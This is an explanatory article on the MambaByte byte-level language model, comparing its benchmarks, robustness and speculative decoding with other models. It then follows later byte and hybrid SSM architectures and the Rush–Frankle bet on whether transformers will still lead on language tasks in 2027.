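The argument makes byte modelling with Mamba plausible, but it is only about capacity. The model may not learn to use all those numbers well, and it has to retain a detail through four times as many updates as a subword model would. The transformer's much larger store also gives it direct access to every earlier token.

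### Results against other byte models

The first comparison gave MambaByte and MegaByte the same amount of computation per byte. MegaByte had about 1 billion parameters and MambaByte 353 million, because most of MegaByte's parameters run only once per patch rather than for every byte. The comparison measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of test text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

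| | Training bytes | PG19 | Stories | Other books | Technical papers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 320M | 80B | 1.057 | 1.064 | 1.097 | 0.816 | 0.575 |
| MegaByte | 80B | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.007 | 0.678 | 0.411 |
| MambaByte | 30B | 0.930 | 0.908 | 0.966 | 0.663 | 0.396 |

MambaByte performed best on all five datasets, with less than 40% as much training as MegaByte. However, the results in the first two rows come from the MegaByte paper, and only PG19 has a standard test set. Wang and colleagues drew their own random test samples for the other four datasets, so the models were probably tested on different passages.

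A smaller comparison on PG19 is better controlled because Wang and colleagues trained every model themselves, with roughly 350 to 370 million parameters each and the same choice of three learning rates. MambaByte reached the byte-level transformer's loss with less than a third of the computation. MegaByte and the transformer performed about equally well for a given amount of computation, which suggests that patches reduced the computation used in training without making it more effective.

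### Does it outperform subword transformers?

The abstract describes MambaByte as competitive with state-of-the-art subword transformers, and even able to outperform them. The evidence is a larger test on PG19, which converts every score to perplexity per word:

| Model | Input | Training text, in bytes | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-Recurrent Transformer, 1.3B | Subwords | Unknown | 26.5 |
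| Perceiver AR, 975M | Subwords | 1,680B | 28.9 |
| **MambaByte, 972M** | Bytes | 150B | 33.0 |
| Routing Transformer, 490M | Subwords | 330B | 33.2 |
| Compressive Transformer | Subwords | 400B | 33.6 |
| Mamba, 1.03B | Subwords | 600B | 33.9 |
| Transformer-XL | Subwords | 400B | 36.3 |
| MegaByte, 1.3B + 350M | Bytes | 400B | 36.4 |

MambaByte beats three of the five subword transformers, two of them narrowly, and loses clearly to the two strongest, so "competitive" is fair but "outperform" holds only for the weaker baselines. All the transformer scores come from earlier papers, whose models differ in size, training and context length. Wang and colleagues also gave MambaByte an advantage by testing it with four times the context it had in training. Earlier in training, a longer test context lowered the same model's score from 0.883 to 0.863 bits per byte, equivalent to about 8% lower perplexity.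 Without a gain of that size, its perplexity would have been about 36, worse than that of the Routing and Compressive transformers.

The comparison with subword Mamba is more informative, since Wang and colleagues trained both models with the same amount of computation and tested them the same way. MambaByte's lead is tiny, about 0.851 against 0.857 bits per byte. But PG19 has only 11.7 billion bytes of training text, so MambaByte went through it about 13 times and subword Mamba about 51 times. A subword model can read about four times as much text for the same computation, but this helps little when the extra text is repeated, and subword Mamba improved little after the first 150 billion bytes. It also got close to its best score with 2.2 times less computation than MambaByte. On a larger collection of text, the subword model might well have come out ahead.

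### Noise and long passages

To test robustness, Wang and colleagues divided the PG19 test books into chunks of 100 words, corrupted every other chunk and measured perplexity on the clean ones. The test therefore shows how much damage a corrupted context does to the prediction of normal text. These are the increases in perplexity:

| Corruption | Subword Mamba | MambaByte |
|---|---|---|
| Drop 30% of bytes | +213.2 | +31.7 |
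| Swap neighbouring bytes, 30% | +630.6 | +28.7 |
| Capitalise 30% of letters | +18.3 | +5.5 |
| Random capitals throughout | +20.8 | +7.7 |
| Repeat bytes, 30% | +28.4 | +26.6 |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | +58,300 | +28.3 |

MambaByte did better under every type of noise, though repeated letters hurt both models almost equally. The subword model failed completely in the last row, presumably because the spaces reduce its input to single letters, which were rare in its training data.

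Both versions of Mamba also handled passages up to 64 times as long as those in training, or about half a million bytes, without collapsing as transformers do beyond their training length. This shows that the state remains stable, but not that the model uses distant text, since a model can predict most bytes from the recent past. The published samples suggest a limited ability to stay coherent over longer passages. A continuation of the novel *Baby Mine* keeps the characters Alfred and Jimmy throughout, but doesn't sustain the plot and describes "a thick autumn rain" in early March.

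### Faster generation with a subword assistant

MambaByte has to produce about four bytes, one after another, for every subword, and subword Mamba generated text 2.8 times as fast. Wang and colleagues closed most of this gap by adapting speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

1. A subword Mamba with 110 million parameters drafts three subwords and saves its state after each.
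2. MambaByte reads the draft as bytes and checks them all in one parallel scan, which is much faster than generating them one by one.
3. It accepts bytes up to the first one that is not among its own three most likely choices, and discards the rest.
4. MambaByte then writes its own bytes until it reaches a boundary such as a space, and drafting resumes from there.

If the draft contains "slept soundly" and MambaByte rejects the "u", it keeps "slept so" and might continue with "ftly" and a space. If it handed generation back after correcting only one byte, the drafting model would have to continue from "sof", which its vocabulary might not contain.

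Averaged over 100 prompts, this made generation 2.6 times as fast, close to the speed of subword Mamba. The output differs slightly from what MambaByte would have written alone, because any drafted byte among its top three choices passes, even if its probability is tiny. After a "q", for example, "u" is almost certain, but the second and third choices would also pass. Standard speculative decoding instead accepts and rejects drafts at random in proportions that preserve the large model's probabilities exactly. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the results matched the text that MambaByte generates by always choosing its most likely byte. On a scale where that text scores 1, the assisted output scored 0.89 and subword Mamba's output 0.10. Stricter checking would bring the output closer to MambaByte's own but reject more of the draft.

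The paper also states that MambaByte generates text 2.6 times as fast as MegaByte, a separate result that happens to have the same figure. The MegaByte paper gives a time of 93 seconds for generating 8,192 bytes, and a 1.6-billion-parameter MambaByte took 36 seconds on different hardware. The 2.6 appears to be the ratio of these two times. On the same hardware as MambaByte, an open-source reimplementation of MegaByte took 265 seconds, which would make MambaByte about 7.4 times as fast, though the reimplementation may have been slower than the original.

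### Byte-level models after MambaByte

Later work mostly returned to grouping bytes, but with boundaries that depend on the text. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) place the boundaries according to how uncertain the next byte is, so predictable stretches form long groups and receive less computation. They studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training text, and report the first byte-level model to match subword models at scale.

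In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) let the model learn the chunk boundaries itself. In their H-Net, a few Mamba-2 layers read the bytes, and a new chunk starts wherever neighbouring vectors differ enough. A transformer processes one vector per chunk, and more Mamba-2 layers turn the result back into bytes. Chunks averaged slightly under five bytes, about the length of a subword.

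Their experiments include the comparison that PG19 was too small to provide. All the models read the same web text, about 460 billion bytes of it, and most used about the same computation per byte:

| Model | Parameters | Bits per byte | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword transformer | 760M | 0.756 | 53.3 |
| Byte transformer, local attention | 210M | 0.859 | 44.1 |
| "MambaByte" | 190M | 0.845 | 44.3 |
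| H-Net, one level of chunks | 680M | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| H-Net, two levels of chunks | 870M | 0.743 | 55.5 |

Hwang and colleagues built the "MambaByte" in this table from 28 Mamba-2 layers, and it is not the model that Wang and colleagues trained. They made it small because a model that runs every layer on every byte must have far fewer parameters to use the same amount of computation. The subword transformer beat it by a wide margin. A byte transformer with full attention matched its 0.845 but needed more than twice the computation. Mamba therefore handles raw bytes better than attention does, but with equal computation it does not make up for the length of byte sequences.

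The advantage in robustness also looks smaller here. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, corrupting the input reduced the rebuilt MambaByte's accuracy from 42.0% to 30.9% and the subword transformer's from 54.5% to 30.9%. MambaByte lost less only because it started lower. The two-level H-Net reached 38.0% on the corrupted text, so a byte model can be both accurate and robust.

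Mamba layers were important to H-Net's success. Replacing them with attention in the parts that read and write bytes gave the worst results of any combination tested, even though it used more computation. Mamba layers also helped when the input was already split into subwords, so Hwang and colleagues attribute the benefit to Mamba's ability to compress a sequence rather than to anything special about bytes.

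In 2026, researchers were still working on byte models and had not settled on a design. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) addresses a weakness of patches, which is that bytes late in a patch depend on a summary that covers only the text before the patch. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) can compress text without losing any bytes because it splits the text at each level into a coarse summary and the fine detail needed to reconstruct it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) keeps every byte separate throughout the network, as MambaByte does, but uses transformers with a mixture of attention types and reduces computation by activating only some of the parameters for each byte.

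## The wager, the talk "Do we need attention?" and the turn to hybrids

In 2022 Rush made a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that helped businesses train their own models. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027, and Rush bet that it would not. As of early December 2026, the bet has less than a month to run.

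### The case on each side

When Rush spoke to Potts in October 2022, he had recently prepared a student talk on how transformers had changed in five years. He said that their core structure had not changed in any important way. Progress had come from datasets, pretraining and various extensions, and code from 2017 still looked much like current code. S4 was different enough to suggest that the next five years might not follow the same pattern. Rush called himself an optimist about scientific exploration and said he wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, in a lab with a relatively small budget, could come up with something radically new.

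Even so, he told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Very large models require years of planning, and their developers have good reason to avoid major changes, even if a better architecture exists. Rush also described a feedback loop in which hardware makers build chips to suit transformers, which makes transformers more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. He considered the wager as much about the sociology of science as about language processing, so losing it would not show that attention is the best way to process language.

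Frankle's main argument was historical. In *Jonathan Frankle*, a 2023 Gradient Dissent interview, he pointed out that convolutional and recurrent networks had both lasted a long time, and said that useful new inductive biases are hard to find. He also thought attention used too little compute to need replacing, since the feed-forward layers use far more in models with more than ten billion parameters. That is true for short texts. But in a standard transformer of width 4,096, once a token has about 25,000 predecessors, comparing it with them takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer. His argument about compute has therefore weakened as models have begun to handle longer texts.

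Frankle had practical reasons for caution too. He told Latent Space, in *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, that approximations to attention had often disappointed MosaicML when its researchers implemented them. The company used ordinary quadratic attention in MPT-7B, its seven-billion-parameter model, because it was known to work. By November 2024 he was still confident in transformers, according to a TubeGraph summary of a later interview, and called it "ahistorical" to expect something to suddenly far outperform them. But he came close to Rush's view in thinking it unclear whether transformers were fundamentally better than LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, or had simply received more of the field's effort.

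### The talk and the link between attention and recurrence

Rush developed the subject of the bet into a talk, *Do we need Attention?*, for the 2023 conference on machine learning and systems (MLSys). In the abstract, he attributes large language models to engineering that made transformers bigger, faster and longer-range. He then asks whether attention is central to the success of pretraining, or whether alternatives deserve large-scale systems of their own. Comparisons of running speed also reflect this engineering, since attention software has had years of work and its rivals have had much less.

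The talk concentrated on models with fixed routing, such as S4 and BiGS. Mamba, which appeared a few months later and soon became the strongest challenger to attention, does not use fixed routing. Interconnects' *State-space LLMs* (2023) recommends the talk for its account of an "RNN revival" and of the effect of removing the softmax from attention.

Removing it turns attention into a recurrent network. Without the softmax and the scaling factor, the output at position t is the sum of all values so far, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the current query:

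yₜ = Σⱼ≤ₜ vⱼ(kⱼ · qₜ)

The query is the same in every term, so it can come out of the sum. The model then needs only a running total S, which it updates at each token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ
yₜ = Sₜqₜ

This is linear attention, in which S has a fixed size, so the model no longer has to store every key and value. The update is also linear, as in an SSM, with the key acting as B, the query as C and the value as the input. Interconnects reproduces a puzzle in which Rush says that attention and RNNs are distinct, but linear attention is one kind of linear RNN.

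### What a fixed-size state loses

The same equations show the main weakness of models without attention. Suppose that keys have two numbers and values have one, so that the state also has two numbers, and the model stores three pairs:

| Key | Value | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 7 | (5, 7) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (11, 15) |

With two pairs stored, the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. With three, it returns 11, because the third key overlaps with the first. In two dimensions, any third key must overlap with at least one of the other two. Ordinary attention keeps the three pairs separate, and its softmax can put almost all the weight on the matching key. Real states are far larger and Mamba can skip a pair, but it has to select which pairs to store before a later question arrives.

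In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) proved that this limitation applies to copying. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so a model that has only its state can reproduce at most 2ᵇ different texts. There are 2⁸ᴸ possible texts of L bytes, so copying an arbitrary one requires a state of at least 8L bits. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its size.

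The bound is loose. At 16 bits per number, the 2.75 million numbers in MambaByte's state could in principle hold about 5.5 million random bytes, hundreds of times the length of its training passages. In practice, models have trouble well before reaching that limit. Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learned to copy more efficiently than SSMs, and that pretrained transformers were much better at retrieving information from context. The difficulty therefore lies partly in learning to use the state, not only in its size.

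Arora and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Just Read Twice*, whose abstract appears in Latent Space (2024). They analysed set disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets share any member, and found that the memory a model needs depends on which set it reads first. If the smaller set comes first, the model can store it and check each later item against it, but if the larger set comes first, the model has to remember much more.

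This suggests that giving the model the text twice could help, because the first reading can guide what it picks out in the second. Across 16 recurrent language models and six tasks, repetition raised scores by an average of 11.0 points. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the method still processed input 11.9 times as fast as an efficient implementation of attention. The same researchers also built a recurrent model that reads the prompt less sequentially. It reached 99% of a transformer's average quality with 360 million parameters and 96% with 1.3 billion.

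Models without attention can do much worse at associative recall, which requires a model to retrieve something the text earlier paired with a given cue, such as the second half of an unusual name. Interconnects reports that on this task, Hazy Research found that an attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion. The gated convolution model was closer in type to BiGS than to Mamba, so the result is strongest as evidence against fixed routing.

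### A controlled comparison at eight billion parameters

The best evidence on selective SSMs comes from Nvidia, where Waleffe and colleagues trained models with eight billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens, for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). Pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on those that required copying, learning from examples in the prompt, or reasoning over long texts. One such task was a phone book test, in which the model reads a list of names and numbers and must give the number for one name.

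The researchers also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted it would generate text up to eight times as fast. The attention layers were only one in seven of the layers that move information between positions, but they removed most of the pure models' disadvantage. This is strong evidence for Rush's view that transformers use more attention than they need, but much weaker evidence for using none.

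Hybrids had also done well in earlier, smaller experiments. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* describes a 125-million-parameter SSM that kept two attention layers and beat a transformer by 1.0 perplexity on web text. Larger versions, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, also beat transformers on most SuperGLUE language tasks. In December 2023, Together AI released StripedHyena, a seven-billion-parameter hybrid. Interconnects found it comparable to Mistral 7B, a leading transformer of that size, but preferred Mistral's answers in a side-by-side trial.

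### Converting a trained transformer

Pretraining a competitive model from scratch costs far more than most university groups can afford. Rush, Junxiong Wang, Tri Dao and others later avoided that cost by starting from transformers that companies had already trained. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), they used the correspondence between linear attention and SSMs to convert Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, into a hybrid.

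1. They replaced some of the attention layers with Mamba layers and copied over the old weights. The matrix that had produced keys now produced B, the one for queries produced C, and the one for values produced the input. Only the parameters that control forgetting were new.
2. They trained the Mamba layers to imitate the original model's predictions, a process called distillation, while leaving the feed-forward layers unchanged.
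3. They then tuned the whole model on instructions and on pairs of better and worse answers.

The copied weights gave the new layers a useful start, but the new layers were not equivalent to the old ones because they lacked the softmax. The conversion took about 20 billion tokens of training, compared with the roughly 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.

The best version, converted from the eight-billion-parameter chat model, kept half of the attention layers. It scored 7.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.0 for the original. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, it scored 29.6%, compared with 22.9% for the original. The higher AlpacaEval score is probably due more to the extra tuning than to the new layers, since the conversion gave the model no new source of ability. Wang and colleagues say that versions with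 only a quarter of the attention layers are comparable to the original in chat, but quality declined as they removed more attention.

*M1* (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and so are most affected by attention's growing memory use. Wang, Rush, Dao and colleagues converted a Llama model with three billion parameters, keeping 6 of its 28 attention layers, then trained it on worked mathematical solutions and with reinforcement learning. M1 was only about as accurate as a transformer about half its size that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. But in large batches M1 generated text more than three times as fast as a transformer of the same size. This speed let it produce more attempts in a fixed time and take a majority vote among the answers, which made it more accurate than the DeepSeek model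 given the same time.

Other groups have converted much larger models. LoLCATs first trains linear attention layers to match the outputs of the original attention layers, then adjusts a small number of weights to correct the remaining errors. Its developers used it to convert Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. On a broad test of knowledge, it closed about 78% of the gap that earlier conversion methods had left between the converted models and the originals. Conversion reduces the training needed to adopt SSMs, but someone must first have trained a transformer.

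### Hybrids in production, and a return to full attention

Several developers have since trained large hybrids from scratch. Dubach names Jamba and Qwen3-Next as examples in production in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. AI21 Labs' Jamba (2024) has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses attention in a quarter of its layers and a form of linear attention in the rest. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, both from late 2025, combine a few attention layers with many Mamba-2 layers. All four have open weights, which anyone can download.

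The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, from a hybrid back to full attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, as did its reasoning model MiniMax-M1 (unrelated to Rush's M1). MiniMax-M2, from October 2025, used full attention in every layer. The company said the hybrid had appeared to match full attention on standard benchmarks but showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The supporting software was also less mature. For instance, linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and harder to combine with the reuse of stored prompts.

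Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported a more favourable result the same month. Its Kimi Linear model, with three linear layers for each attention layer, outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. It also used up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. The two reports don't strictly contradict each other, because the companies used different kinds of linear layer and MiniMax was concerned about weaknesses that standard tests had missed. But MiniMax's experience is a reason to be careful with benchmark averages, including Nvidia's.

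Less is known about the closed models that hold many of the top benchmark scores. In 2023, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "Transformer-style" but withheld other details of its architecture. In 2025, Google described Gemini 3 Pro as a transformer with a mixture of experts, in which each token activates only part of the network. These descriptions favour Frankle, although a developer could also use such terms for a model with some linear layers.

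Rush's own work has moved away from the question of whether language models need attention. According to a copy of his home page, he left Cornell in 2026 and now trains coding models at Cursor, a company that makes programming software. In April 2026 he was a guest on The Information Bottleneck podcast, in an episode titled *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush (Cursor/Cornell)*. The conversation lasted more than an hour, and architectures beyond the standard transformer came up only in the last few minutes.

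### What counts as "Transformer-like"

The rise of hybrids has made the wording of the bet more important. Abhinav Venigalla, Frankle's colleague at MosaicML, raised this issue in 2023, telling Latent Space that much depended on what counts as attention. Frankle replied that even a fully connected feed-forward network could pass for a transformer with very simple attention, and joked that Rush had better be generous. The year before, when Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush said he would have to ask Frankle whether one built mostly from transformer blocks would count.

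A trader on *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's play-money prediction market about the wager, reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts. According to the trader, Rush said such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but neither bettor gave a ruling in the replies.

A separate market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, offers a stricter test than the mere presence of attention. It requires attention layers to do most of the mixing between positions, but accepts linear attention. These are the results for four designs under three possible rules:

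| Design | Any attention is enough | Mostly standard attention | Mostly attention, including linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jamba | Yes | No | Disputable |
| Pure Mamba | No | No | Disputable |

Some entries are disputable because the two families are so close. Mamba-2's update can be written as linear attention with a decay factor, so a broad enough definition of attention would include the models Rush was betting on and make the bet almost impossible for him to win. The middle rule gives him his best chance, but he would still need hybrids to lead on most benchmarks.

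Forecasters have generally favoured Frankle. Two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland, wrote a question on the same proposition, which Metaculus opened in May 2024. These are the probabilities that transformers will still lead:

| Date | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus, 13 forecasters | 72% |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, 16 forecasters | 90% |
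| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, 19 forecasters | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

The Metaculus forecast rose while hybrids were spreading, so its forecasters may have expected hybrids to count as transformers, or ordinary transformers to stay ahead. The lower Manifold price is weak evidence that its traders disagreed with them about the technology, because it may also reflect doubt about how the bettors will rule. One Manifold trader who had bet on Rush's side sold their shares for a reason close to Rush's own in 2022. The trader expected researchers to neglect new architectures, this time because reinforcement learning offered a better return on their effort.
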